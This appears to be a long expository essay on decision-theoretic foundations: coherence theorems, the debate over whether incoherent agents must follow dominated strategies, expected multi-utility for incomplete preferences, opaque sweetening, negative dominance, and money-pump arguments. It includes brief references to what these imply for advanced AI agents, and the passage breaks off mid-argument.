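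In 1954, Leonard Savage derived probabilities and utilities together. *On rereading Savage* (2021) contrasts this with the betting argument, which assumes utility in the form of money to obtain probability, and with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which assumes probability to obtain utility. *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*, by Gaifman and Liu, describes Savage's system as starting with possible states of the world, consequences, and acts, which assign a consequence to each state. For instance, carrying an umbrella keeps the agent dry if it rains and burdens it for nothing if it doesn't. If an agent would rather receive a prize if it rains than the same prize if it snows, we can infer that it considers rain more likely.

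Savage's first postulate is that the agent has a complete and transitive ranking of the acts. This is a stronger demand than it looks, because every assignment of consequences to states counts as an act, including one that delivers a sunny picnic if it rains. His theorem doesn't prove that the probabilities and utilities it derives are the agent's real beliefs and desires, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* suggest that this is the best explanation of why they fit the agent's preferences.

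The physicist Richard Cox showed, without mentioning bets or preferences, that if degrees of belief are numbers that obey certain conditions, they are probabilities, possibly on a different scale. Odds of three to one, for example, correspond to a probability of 3/4. One of the conditions, according to Arbital, is that learning A and then B must leave the agent with the same beliefs as learning B and then A. Cox's theorem assumes a kind of completeness for beliefs, since any two numbers can be compared, but it has no bearing on whether the agent's preferences are complete.

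Statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem comes closest to linking expected utility with avoidable losses. Suppose an agent has to choose what to take on a walk, and we know the utility of each choice in each kind of weather.

| Choice | Utility if it rains | Utility if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 8 | 5 |
| Raincoat | 3 | 6 |
| Neither | 0 | 10 |

Neither of the other two options beats the raincoat in both kinds of weather, but tossing a coin to decide between taking the umbrella and taking nothing does, with an average utility of 4 in the rain and 7.5 in the dry. The raincoat also never has the highest expected utility, whatever the chance of rain. The umbrella is best when that chance is above 5/13, and taking nothing is best when it is below. Wald's theorem generalises this to policies that depend on observations, such as a weather forecast. A policy is undominated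 if no other policy does at least as well in every possible world and better in at least one. Every undominated policy maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities to the worlds.

Wald's theorem derives probabilities for an agent that already has a utility function, which supplies the numbers in the table. If the agent has no preference between getting wet and carrying an umbrella but isn't indifferent between them either, there may be no such numbers, and the theorem doesn't apply.

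### The claim that incoherent agents lose something

Many writers on artificial intelligence have drawn from these theorems the stronger conclusion that an agent must either maximise expected utility or be liable to follow dominated strategies. The philosopher Elliott Thornley traces this claim to Omohundro's *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007). Omohundro argued that self-improvement would lead AI systems towards the kind of economic agent that von Neumann had described. He proposed to derive expected utility from an agent's need to avoid "vulnerabilities", rather than starting from the axioms.

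The best-known version is Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). In one example, a trader called Alice starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, and then another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and one orange, three apples fewer than she started with. No fixed exchange rate could justify all these trades, because she gave four apples for each orange and then traded two oranges away for fewer than four apples each.

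Alice lost fruit because her trades were inconsistent, but a trader can avoid such a loss without having a single exchange rate. Another trader might buy an orange for at most two apples and sell one for at least four. No series of these trades can leave her with the same number of oranges and fewer apples. A rate of three apples per orange would explain every trade she accepts, but not her refusal to buy an orange for two and a half apples.

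Yudkowsky also uses a version of the Allais paradox to defend independence. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the same as the first, except that they only get to play if a coin comes up tails. Suppose a switch determines which prize they play for, and it is set to $1 million. Someone with these preferences would pay a penny to change the setting before the toss, and if the coin came up tails she would pay another penny to change it back. She would have done better to leave the switch alone. She loses the pennies because she makes each choice without planning for the next one.

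In a note to *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky acknowledges that none of its demonstrations is a proof. They are meant to make it plausible that a theorem exists, and he names Wald's theorem as the real argument.

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley replied that no such theorem exists. He examined the results people had cited and found that none establishes the claim. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage connect axioms to a utility function but do not involve dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments involve sure losses but constrain only beliefs. Cox's theorem concerns neither losses nor preferences, and Wald's assumes complete and transitive preferences. Thornley concluded that Omohundro had overlooked completeness and so mistaken a ranking without cycles for one that covers every pair.

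Money pump arguments connect incomplete preferences to losses, but Thornley points out that they rely on substantive assumptions about how an agent chooses. He thinks an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid these losses by remembering which options it has turned down.

### What should count as a coherence theorem?

One reader responded to Thornley that the cited results are plainly theorems about coherence. The reader compared denying that they are coherence theorems to denying that there are impossibility theorems about voting because Kenneth Arrow's assumptions do not always hold. The reader proposed a looser definition, under which a coherence theorem shows that an agent who follows certain principles must have a certain property. Thornley accepted that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem would meet this definition, but replied that the claim about dominated strategies would still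 be false.

Arbital's page on coherence theorems mixes the two meanings. It defines them as results showing that an agent must be consistent in some way "or else penalty Y happens", then adds a class of results that involve no penalty. Its examples include von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, where the only consequence of violating an axiom is that the agent has no expected utility representation.

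The same reader doubted that the writers Thornley criticised believed anything so strong. Yudkowsky calls expected utility an "interim answer" to the question of how advanced AI might look to us, but he also writes that failing to fit expected utility "does always correspond to employing dominated strategies". That is hard to read as anything but the claim Thornley rejects.

A theorem can link consistency to losses. Suppose an agent names a price, which may be negative, for moving between any two situations, and nobody can make money by moving it through a series of situations and back to the first. If it would pay to move from A to B and from B to C, it must demand payment to move from C back to A, or it would lose money on the round trip. This theorem rules out cyclic preferences, but it assumes completeness by giving the agent a price for every pair of situations.

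The reader also found completeness reasonable and challenged Thornley to describe a system with incomplete preferences that was intelligent and useful and did not seem foolish. Thornley, writing as EJT, later argued that designers could build an agent that accepts correction by leaving its preferences incomplete. That gives designers a reason to want incomplete preferences, but it does not show that agents trained in other ways will have them.

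*Let's look for coherence theorems*, a follow-up to Thornley's post, tries to state the missing theorem precisely and gives a counterexample. The counterexample is a game in which the player either refuses to play and gets nothing, or names a whole number. She loses if her number matches a hidden one and wins otherwise. She prefers winning to getting nothing, and getting nothing to losing. Refusing is not dominated, because any number she names might be the hidden one.

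Yet refusing cannot maximise expected utility. Let g be the utility the player gains by winning rather than refusing, and l the utility she gives up by losing rather than refusing. Naming a number with probability p of being the hidden one has higher expected utility than refusing whenever (1 − p)g > pl. Since there are infinitely many numbers and their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, some number has a small enough p. The player ranks all three outcomes, so the counterexample does not depend on incomplete preferences.

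It depends on there being infinitely many possible numbers. If there were only a thousand, all equally likely, refusing would maximise expected utility for anyone who considered losing at least 999 times as bad as winning is good. According to the post, the conjecture holds for single-turn games by Wald's theorem. The post leaves open whether it holds for games with a fixed limit on the number of turns.

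### Bales's three premises

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) turns the claim about losses into a three-premise argument about artificial general intelligence, meaning systems roughly as capable as humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks.

- Exploitability: for each of the four axioms, an agent that violates it would accept a series of trades that leads to a guaranteed loss.
- Avoidance: artificial general intelligence will not be exploitable in this way.
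- Informativeness: knowing that such a system behaves as if it maximises expected utility helps us predict what it will do.

The first two premises imply that the system will satisfy the axioms, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem then implies that the system will behave as if it maximises expected utility. The third premise makes this conclusion useful. Bales rejects all three premises as stated, though he thinks weaker versions may be worth defending.

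The appeal to exploitability fails because nobody has found a true exploitation argument for continuity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but prefers B to any gamble between A and C, however small the chance of C. Let A− be A minus a penny, and suppose the agent still prefers A− to B. By transitivity, it prefers A− to every such gamble. It would therefore pay a penny to avoid a risk of C, whether that risk is 1% or one in a billion.

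The agent is not certain to lose anything, though its choice may look extravagant. If it had kept the gamble, it might have ended up with C, which it considers much worse than losing a penny. Bales calls this "quasi-exploitability", drawing on a similar argument in Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments*. He doubts that advanced AI would necessarily avoid it. For example, a system that assigned infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people might reasonably pay a fixed price for any reduction in the risk of that suffering.

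Some models drop continuity and replace the single utility with several numbers compared in order, as in the wine drinker's ranking. Bales also suggests keeping continuity as a simplifying assumption, without claiming that a system must satisfy it to avoid losses.

The argument that AI systems will avoid being exploitable is that developers, competition and the systems themselves will all push towards greater competence, and being exploitable makes a system less competent. Bales doubts that anyone would build the necessary money pumps, and replies that satisfying the axioms gives no protection against threats or false information. The effort of satisfying them could also go into other abilities, and checking a very detailed set of options for consistency can take more computation than any system has.

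An AI system might have a reason not to make its successor consistent. Suppose it has the cyclic preferences A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, and it could build a successor that has no cycle and prefers A to C. The successor would pay to exchange C for A. The original system prefers C to A, so it would regard this as paying for something worse. Bales therefore expects pressure towards expected utility mainly in situations that a system often meets, or where somebody is likely to exploit the system.

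He objects that calling a system a utility maximiser is uninformative, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. To make predictions, we would first need to know something about the goals such systems are likely to have.

Bales and Thornley disagree about completeness. Bales suspects that the exploitation argument for it succeeds in his setting, though he does not defend the argument in detail. He attributes the disagreement to their different aims. He wants to model how an AI system behaves, whereas Thornley asks whether the system will actually decide by maximising expected utility.

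The difference in aims cannot settle the matter, because gaps in preferences can affect behaviour. Suppose a traveller has no ranking between the diving trip and the safari without the $50 spending money, and follows Thornley's suggestion of remembering what she has turned down. If she has already turned down the safari with the $50, she will choose the diving trip. If she was never offered it, she may choose the safari without the money. Even if we care only about what she does, we cannot predict both choices from a single ranking of the two holidays. The disagreement also affects the other axioms, because Gustafsson assumes complete preferences when arguing for transitivity and independence.

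## Choosing between gambles when some outcomes are unranked

The traveller who doesn't rank Rome against a coin toss between Paris and the village can still satisfy every axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern except completeness. *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962) develops a theory for such agents that parallels the standard one. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman, 2023) quotes Aumann as calling completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. He thought that other axioms also describe real people inaccurately, but he found completeness hard to accept even as a standard of rationality.

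His theory keeps a single utility function for lotteries, but it is only one-way. Whenever the traveller strictly prefers one lottery to another, the first has the higher expected utility, but the function doesn't show which lotteries she leaves unranked.

In a correction under the same title, Aumann (1964) reported that one of his theorems was false as stated. It holds if we strengthen a continuity assumption, or if a finite number of linear functions define the agent's preferences. Later economists made it standard to use several functions.

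### Several functions instead of one

In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok worked out what remains of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem without completeness. Hara, Ok and Riella (2015), in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, give the exact statement. If there are finitely many outcomes, a preorder over lotteries satisfies continuity and independence if and only if there is a set of utility functions such that, for all lotteries p and q,

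p ≽ q exactly when every function in the set gives p at least as high an expected utility as q.

Economists call this an expected multi-utility representation. Continuity here means that if the agent weakly prefers each lottery in one sequence to the corresponding lottery in another, and the sequences converge to p and q respectively, then p ≽ q.

The argument for the theorem treats each lottery as a list of probabilities. Independence implies that the agent's preference between two lotteries depends only on the difference between them. Suppose p − q = p′ − q′. Then an even mixture of p and q′ is the same lottery as an even mixture of p′ and q. By independence, p ≽ q exactly when the agent weakly prefers this lottery to an even mixture of q and q′. Independence gives the same condition for p′ ≽ q′, so p ≽ q exactly when p′ ≽ q′.

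We call the difference p − q between two lotteries acceptable if p is at least as good as q. Independence lets us scale acceptable differences up or down, and transitivity lets us add them, so they form a cone. Continuity ensures that the cone includes its boundary. Every such cone is the overlap of half-spaces. Each half-space is defined by a list of weights, one for each outcome, and contains the differences whose weighted sum is at least zero. Each list of weights is a utility function, because the weighted sum of p − q is the expected utility of p minus that of q.

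Two functions are enough for the traveller. Both assign 1 to Paris and 0 to the village, but one assigns 0.4 to Rome and the other assigns it 0.7.

| Option | Expected utility if Rome is worth 0.4 | Expected utility if Rome is worth 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Rome | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Even chance of Paris or the village | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Even chance of Paris or Rome | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| 80% chance of Paris, otherwise the village | 0.8 | 0.8 |

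She strictly prefers the third option to the first two, because it scores higher in both columns. She doesn't rank the first against the second, or the third against the fourth. Adding functions that give Rome a value between 0.4 and 0.7 wouldn't change these preferences, because each such function gives every lottery the same weighted average of its two scores here.

The same two functions can also describe someone who ranks every pair of lotteries. Hara and colleagues consider a person who finds one lottery at least as good as another whenever at least one function scores it at least as high. Her indifference, like the coffee drinker's, is not transitive. She would be indifferent between Rome and a 50% chance of Paris, and between Rome and a 60% chance of Paris, but she would prefer the 60% chance to the 50% chance.

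Gaps in an agent's preferences can come from its beliefs as well as its tastes. In Truman Bewley's model, which Nakamura and Yanagita (2025) explain in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, an agent has one utility function and several probability distributions. It weakly prefers one prospect to another when the first has at least as high an expected utility under every distribution.

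### Opaque sweetening

Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide which of two boxes will hold the Fabergé egg (A) and which the wedding album (B), then adds a dollar to the right-hand box. The agent sees where the dollar goes but not which item is in which box. It has no ranking between the egg and the album, even when a dollar is added to either one.

| Choice | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left-hand box | A | B |
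| Right-hand box | B+ | A+ |

The agent may take the right-hand box. The philosopher Caspar Hare raised the problem in *Take the Sugar* (2010), where he asked whether the agent must take that box. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) presents the case as a conflict between two principles.

- Stochastic dominance: the agent must prefer one gamble to another if, for every possible outcome, the first is at least as likely to give it something at least as good, and for some outcome the first is more likely to do so.
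- Statewise maximality: if the agent may, in every state of the world, lack a preference for the first gamble's outcome over the second's, then it may also lack a preference for the first gamble.

Stochastic dominance requires the right-hand box, which offers the same chances of the same two items with a dollar added. Statewise maximality permits either box, because the agent prefers neither B+ to A nor A+ to B. Expected multi-utility also requires the right-hand box, because every utility function assigns a higher value to A+ than to A and to B+ than to B.

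The usual definition of stochastic dominance needs correcting when some outcomes are unranked. Suppose an agent prefers one bundle of fruit to another only if it has at least as much of each fruit and more of one. The agent can choose a gamble with a 70% chance of two apples and two oranges and a 30% chance of nothing, or a gamble with equal chances of just the two apples, just the two oranges, or all four. Under the usual definition, the agent must prefer the first gamble, although the second always gives it some fruit. Lederman adopts a correction due to Jeffrey Russell. One gamble dominates another if we can divide the probability in each into pieces and pair each piece with an equally likely piece of the other, so that the dominant gamble's outcome is at least as good in every pair and better in at least one. With the boxes, we can pair A+ with A and B+ with B, so the right-hand box still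 dominates.

Hare gave arguments on both sides, and Bales, Cohen and Handfield examine them in detail in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*. One argument for the right-hand box is that the dollar counts in its favour and the agent knows of nothing that favours the other box.

Bales and colleagues reply that we cannot always count such considerations separately. In their example, a charity puts vouchers for a suit shop (A) and a casual clothes shop (B) in two boxes, adds a dollar to the right-hand box, and adds a suit to both boxes if the coin lands heads.

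| Choice | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left-hand box | B and a suit | A |
| Right-hand box | A, a suit and a dollar | B and a dollar |

Somebody who badly wants both casual clothes and a suit should take the left-hand box, because only that box might give her both. The argument from the dollar therefore fails, since the boxes differ in more than the dollar even though each has the same chance of containing each voucher and the suit. Her choice is consistent with stochastic dominance, which does not require the right-hand box because the two boxes offer different chances of the combinations she cares about.

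Hare's other argument for taking the dollar uses a single box that holds either the egg or the album. The agent can take the box alone or the box with a dollar. The agent must obviously take the dollar, and its chances of getting each item are the same as in the original problem. Hare leaned towards prospectism, which permits a choice if it maximises expected utility under some completion of the agent's preferences.

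Bales and colleagues object that the two cases differ when the odds change. With one box, the agent should take the dollar whatever the chance that the box holds the egg, but with two boxes, they say, prospectism requires the right-hand box only when the odds are exactly even. This difference is real, but it seems less damaging than they suggest. If the egg is probably on the left, choosing a box is largely choosing between the egg and the album, which the agent does not rank. The requirement can also hold when the odds are slightly uneven. If every completion values the two items within $100 of each other, prospectism requires the right-hand box whenever the chance that it holds the egg is between 49.5% and 50.5%.

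### Deferring to a better-informed self

The main argument for permitting either box is based on what the agent would think if it could look inside. However the coin landed, the agent would see the egg in one box and the album in the other, and the dollar would not give it a preference, so it would regard either box as acceptable. Since it knows this in advance, Hare argued, it may also regard either box as acceptable before looking.

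Francis and Gustafsson reply that we should not always adopt the attitudes we know we would have with full information. Suppose one ticket gives A+ on heads and A on tails, and another gives A on heads and A+ on tails. The agent knows it will not be indifferent between the tickets once the coin lands, but it should be indifferent before the toss.

One could limit deference to attitudes that settle which choices are acceptable. But suppose somebody can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet. She knows her informed self would find not betting unacceptable, because one of the bets is sure to win, yet it may still be irrational for her to bet. Francis and Gustafsson therefore consider the argument shaky without some special reason to defer to a better-informed self who lacks a preference.

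The philosopher Miriam Schoenfield offers a possible reason. Choosing well should help us get outcomes we prefer, and the agent is certain that the right-hand box contains nothing it prefers to the contents of the left.

Francis and Gustafsson ask how this concern for outcomes should apply across different states. A natural method is to count a state in favour of a gamble if the agent prefers that gamble's outcome there, and to treat the state as neutral if the agent prefers neither outcome. This supports statewise maximality, but it also supports a stricter principle, which requires the agent to prefer one gamble to another if it prefers the first gamble's outcome in some state and the second's in none. The following example has three gambles over three equally likely states.

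| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | A+ | B | A |
| G₂ | A | A+ | B |
| G₃ | B | A | A+ |

In state 1 the agent prefers G₁'s outcome to G₂'s, and in the other two states it has no preference between them, so it must prefer G₁ to G₂. By the same reasoning, it must prefer G₂ to G₃ because of state 2, and G₃ to G₁ because of state 3. These preferences form a cycle, even though all three gambles give the same chances of A+, A and B.

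The cycle refutes only the stricter principle. Statewise maximality allows an agent to have no preference among the three gambles, and such an agent has no cycle. The problem affects part of Bales and colleagues' view. They defend statewise maximality under the name "Competitiveness" but also find a stronger version plausible, and that version produces the same cycle of choices when applied to two gambles at a time.

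Francis and Gustafsson also argue separately against statewise maximality itself. Their argument relies on transitivity and on Savage's sure-thing principle, under which states where two gambles have the same outcome make no difference to how the agent should rank them. They also assume that if one outcome is at least as good as another in every respect, the agent doesn't care which side of a fair coin brings which. For example, if a fair coin toss will give someone either an apple or poison, she should not mind whether heads or tails brings the apple. The same goes for an orange and poison.

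So she should not mind which side brings the apple and which brings the orange, even if she does not rank the two fruits.

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | apple | orange | poison |
| Second | poison | orange | apple |
| Third | orange | poison | apple |
| Fourth | orange | apple | poison |

Each gamble after the first takes the previous one and swaps poison with a fruit between two equally likely states. She is indifferent to each swap, so by transitivity she is indifferent between the first gamble and the fourth. These two differ only in which of the first two states gives the apple and which gives the orange. Both give poison in the third state, so by the sure-thing principle we can ignore that state.

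The same reasoning applies to the egg and the album. The agent should be indifferent between the left-hand box and a gamble that pays B on heads and A on tails. The right-hand box adds a dollar to that gamble's prize whichever way the coin lands, so by transitivity the agent should prefer it to the left-hand box. Anyone who wants to permit choosing the left-hand box has to reject one of the premises, and the one about poison is hard to reject.

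Statewise maximality can also permit choosing the worse of two gambles when each involves only one good. Lederman (2023), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, describes Mira, who loves marbles and matchsticks but has no settled rate of exchange between them. She values every extra marble equally and every extra matchstick equally, and she is risk-neutral. In one game, she loses four matchsticks if a coin lands heads and wins four if it lands tails, for an average gain of zero. In the other, she loses two marbles on heads and wins four on tails, for an average gain of one marble. She should prefer the second game. But she may well not rank losing two marbles against losing four matchsticks, and she may not rank winning four marbles against winning four matchsticks. Statewise maximality then permits her to choose the first game.

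Deferentialism, a theory that Hare built on the argument from deference and eventually rejected, is even more permissive. It lets an agent evaluate a gamble using a different completion in each state. Mira could therefore turn down a coin toss in which she would win a hundred matchsticks on heads and lose one on tails. She could do this by using a completion that gives matchsticks almost no weight if the coin lands heads and another that gives them great weight if it lands tails.

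### Negative dominance

Someone who rejects statewise maximality can still hold that a preference between gambles must come from a preference between their outcomes. Negative dominance is the principle that an agent prefers one gamble to another only if it prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. Taking the right-hand box is compatible with this principle because the agent prefers A+ to A, even though they occur on different sides of the coin.

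Lederman shows that negative dominance conflicts with the independence axiom for agents like Mira. In his Hard Game, she gains four matchsticks and loses two marbles on heads, and loses two matchsticks and gains four marbles on tails. She ranks neither result against what she has now, so negative dominance forbids her to prefer the game. But the game gives her an extra matchstick and an extra marble on average, and independence requires her to prefer it, as we can show in three steps.

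| Step | Equally likely changes in (matchsticks, marbles) | Compared with what she has |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4), (0, −4) | equally good |
| 2 | (4, 0), (−4, 4), (0, 4), (4, −4) | better |
| 3 | (4, −2), (−2, 4) | better |

In step 1, an even chance of winning or losing four matchsticks is worth nothing to her, and so is the same bet in marbles. By independence, a coin toss that decides which bet she plays is also worth nothing. Step 2 improves two of the results, adding four marbles when she loses matchsticks and four matchsticks when she loses marbles. In step 3, we pair the changes (−4, 4) and (0, 4), which include the same number of marbles, so an even chance of each is worth their average, (−2, 4). Likewise, (4, 0) and (4, −4) average to (4, −2). Replacing each pair with its average gives the Hard Game, so she must prefer the Hard Game to what she has.

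The conflict does not depend on Mira's unusual precision about risk. In his more formal paper, Lederman proves versions of the result for agents who dislike risk, agents who care less about each extra item, and agents who accept a trade between the two goods if the terms are favourable enough.

If Mira keeps independence, as expected multi-utility requires, she has to give up negative dominance. Lederman finds the resulting behaviour bizarre. Mira has no preference between her present collection and either possible result of the Hard Game, yet she must choose a coin toss between those results over her collection, even though tosses themselves don't appeal to her. The pattern is less mysterious in a group. Two pizza eaters with different tastes might both welcome a coin toss between two pizzas, even though each of them would have vetoed one of the pizzas.

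Mira could instead keep negative dominance and give up independence. Lederman constructs a theory on which a gamble is worth its average whenever she can rank all its possible results against one another. She would then accept a coin toss that gains her four of each item or loses her two of each, but she would not have to prefer the Hard Game. He proves that this theory is consistent with stochastic dominance. But steps 1 and 3 of the argument fail on this theory, and he would like an explanation of why. The usual case against independence, based on the Allais paradox, relies on a dislike of risk, which Mira doesn't have.

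She can also keep both principles by ranking fewer gambles. Suppose she prefers one gamble to another only when every utility function that never falls as she gains marbles or matchsticks gives the first at least as high an expected utility as the second, and some such function gives it a higher one. This amounts to ranking gambles by the corrected version of stochastic dominance alone. The argument for the Hard Game then fails at step 1, because she no longer treats a bet on matchsticks as worth its average. But she also has no preference between taking and refusing the toss that could win her a hundred matchsticks or lose her one, which is a lot of indecision for someone choosing between amounts of a single good.

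### A choice of pay packages

Francis and Gustafsson test negative dominance on a more ordinary decision. A new employee can choose a salary of $160,000 with 35 days of holiday, or a gamble with an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. Suppose she values money and holidays linearly but is unsure how much a day of holiday is worth, and any value from $1,000 to $4,000 seems reasonable to her.

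| Package | Value at $1,000 a day | Value at $4,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| $160,000 and 35 days | $195,000 | $300,000 |
| $100,000 and 55 days | $155,000 | $320,000 |
| $200,000 and 5 days | $205,000 | $220,000 |
| Even chance of the last two | $180,000 | $270,000 |

She doesn't rank the sure package against either of the others, because in each pair one package pays more and the other gives more days off. But compared with the gamble's average, the sure package pays $10,000 more and gives her five more days off. Preferring it to the gamble seems sensible, yet this violates negative dominance, because she doesn't prefer the sure package to either of the gamble's possible results.

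Francis and Gustafsson conclude that negative dominance puts too much weight on a person's overall ranking of the outcomes and too little on the reasons behind it. She cares about money and holidays, and the sure package offers more of both on average. They make a similar point about someone who does not rank being a lawyer against being a poet, and whose career will be decided by a coin toss. If swapping the careers assigned to heads and tails adds a dollar to their salary, the swap improves their finances without changing their prospects of fulfilment.

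The salary example is persuasive partly because the better option is also the safe one, so a reader who dislikes risk has another reason to agree. We can remove that extra reason by reducing the sure package to $140,000 with 25 days. It is then worth $165,000 at the lower rate and $240,000 at the higher one. The employee still doesn't rank it against either of the other packages, but she must now prefer the gamble. If she takes the gamble, she knows she will end up with a package she does not prefer to the one she gave up. Preferring the gamble seems less obviously right, although the reasoning about averages is the same.

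### What an agent with gaps has to accept

An agent with gaps like Mira's has to give up some principle that looks reasonable.

| Way of choosing | Boxes with the egg and album | Hard Game | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected multi-utility, valuing each good linearly | must take the dollar | must prefer to play | violates negative dominance |
| Lederman's alternative | must take the dollar | no preference | violates independence |
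| Stochastic dominance alone | must take the dollar | no preference | leaves many gambles over one good unranked |
| Deferentialism | may take either box | may play or decline | violates stochastic dominance |

The first option seems best to me for an agent that faces many gambles, because it gives definite advice and keeps the reasoning about averages that makes the salary case convincing. Its drawback is that the agent will sometimes prefer a gamble even though it prefers none of the possible results to what it already has.

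An expected utility maximiser with complete preferences doesn't face this choice. For such an agent, negative dominance requires only that one gamble be at least as good as another when each of its possible outcomes is at least as good as each of the other's, and expected utility maximisers always satisfy that. Lederman accepts that the puzzle is therefore some evidence that rationality requires complete preferences, but he does not think it is strong evidence. Friendship or achievement makes one life better than another, and he sees no reason why the "better than" relation should be complete just because that would make gambles easier to compare. If Mira knew that neither of two outcomes was better for her and that they were not equally good, it is hard to see what we could say to persuade her to prefer one.

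## Money-pump arguments for ranking every pair

We could tell someone like Mira that she may lose something she wants by leaving options unranked. Money-pump arguments are meant to show this by describing a series of offers that would leave her worse off by her own standards. Philosophers first used them against people whose preferences form a cycle, and the argument against leaving options unranked builds on that case.

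### Why a cycle forces a loss

*Money-Pump Arguments* opens with a story based on a 1955 example by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes. A dean has three contracts for a new member of staff.

| Contract | Position | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| A | full professor | $5,000 |
| B | associate professor | $5,500 |
| C | assistant professor | $6,000 |

She prefers A to B and B to C, because each time she gets more prestige for only slightly less money. But she prefers C to A, because C pays enough more to outweigh A's prestige. She starts with A. The dean offers her C in exchange for A and $20, then B in exchange for C and $20, then A in exchange for B and $20. She accepts every offer and ends up with the contract she started with, having paid $60.

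Her mistake was to treat each offer as if it were the last. If she knows all the offers in advance, she can use backward induction, predicting her later choices and taking them into account in her earlier ones. Suppose for simplicity that only the final exchange costs money, and let A− be contract A with $20 less. She prefers A− to B, so she would accept the last offer. Accepting the second offer would therefore lead to A−, which she likes less than C, so she would refuse it. That makes the first offer a choice between C and A, and she takes C and pays nothing.

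The dean can get round this by changing the order. Suppose she keeps A unless she accepts one of three new offers, and the first one she accepts ends the meeting.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses | Where refusing leads in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A− | she hears offer 2 | B |
| 2 | B | she hears offer 3 | C |
| 3 | C | she keeps A | A |

She would accept the third offer, because she prefers C to A. Refusing the second offer would therefore lead to C, and she prefers B to C, so she would accept that offer too. Refusing the first offer would then lead to B, and she prefers A− to B. So she accepts the first offer and pays $20 for a contract she could have kept for nothing. She has a strict preference at every step, so her preferences don't permit any other choice. If small changes in price don't alter her preferences, a longer list of offers can make her pay more than $1,000,000.

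Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) had already described a pump that works against people who look ahead, in which the exploiter persists after a refusal. Backward induction in such a pump can require the victim to expect that she will choose sensibly even after choosing foolishly. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020) avoids this requirement by using problems in which every choice that backward induction recommends ends the series, as accepting an offer does here. The victim then has to trust her own judgement only at points she can reach without making a mistake.

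Someone might object that she never had the option of keeping A, because her later self would take C and she could not prevent it. Gustafsson replies that the argument is aimed at her preferences, not her first choice. She can't keep A because her preferences form a cycle.

The order of the offers matters because people plan in different ways. A myopic chooser treats each choice as her last. A naive chooser picks an acceptable plan from those still available, without asking whether she would later abandon it. A sophisticated chooser uses backward induction. The dean's original offers work on myopic and naive choosers, and the reordered ones work on sophisticated choosers. A myopic chooser would pay nothing in the reordered version, because she prefers A to both A− and B and would take only C. Gustafsson has since set out a single pump that works on all three in *A Universal Money Pump for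 the Myopic, Naive, and Minimally Sophisticated*.

Whichever option she takes, she will prefer another, like the agent comparing three holidays, so she can't avoid dominated strategies altogether. Paying for A is a more specific fault. A− is the same contract with less money, so even someone who sees nothing wrong with the cycle would find it hard to defend ending up with A− when A was free.

### Why a gap only permits a loss

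The traveller from earlier holds a ticket for a safari with $50 of spending money (A). She strictly prefers it to the safari without the money (A−), but she doesn't rank a diving trip (B) against either. A travel agent offers her B in exchange for A. If she accepts, he then offers her A− in exchange for B.

She does not prefer A to B, so her preferences don't rule out the first exchange. Nor do they rule out the second, since she does not prefer B to A−. If she accepts both, she has given up $50 for nothing, even though she knew about both offers from the start.

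Her preferences don't require her to make either exchange, however. If she tossed a fair coin at each offer, she would lose the $50 only a quarter of the time. Otherwise she would end up with A or B, and she has no complaint about either. Gustafsson calls a pump forcing if rationality requires the agent to go along with it at every step, and non-forcing if rationality always permits going along but does not always require it. The dean's reordered offers are forcing, and the travel agent's are non-forcing. The travel agent's offers are also a poor way to make money, since they may result only in swapping a diving trip for a safari.

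A theory of choice that merely permits such a loss might still be defective. Peterson (2015), in *Prospectism and the weak money pump argument*, raises this objection to prospectism, which lets an agent choose by any completion of its preferences. The traveller can justify the first exchange with a completion that ranks diving above both safaris, and the second with one that ranks both safaris above diving. Peterson argues that we should reject any theory that permits choices the agent knows in advance will lead to a sure loss. The objection seems fair, but it counts against choosing one step at a time, and not obviously against having a gap in her preferences. She could not justify both exchanges if she had to use the same completion for both.

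The traveller could protect herself by following Bewley's rule and keeping what she holds unless she strictly prefers what is on offer. She would then refuse the diving trip and keep her $50. But the same rule can cost her money in the reverse case. Let A+ be the safari with $100 of spending money. The travel agent will exchange A for B and B for A+, but not A for A+ directly.

She strictly prefers the safari with an extra $50 (A+) to the safari alone (A), but doesn't rank the diving trip (B) against either. Under Bewley's rule, she refuses to exchange A for B, so she keeps A and misses A+. Looking ahead doesn't help if she expects to go on following the rule, because once she had B she would refuse to exchange it for A+. Nobody has taken money from her, but her strategy was dominated, since accepting both exchanges would have given her the same safari and an extra $50.

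### Gustafsson's precautionary principle

Gustafsson first argues that the traveller was wrong to exchange A for B, in order to build a forcing pump against gaps. His principle, slightly simplified, is that an agent should not give up X for a later choice between Y and X−, a worse version of X, unless she strictly prefers Y to X−. He derives this principle from four premises.

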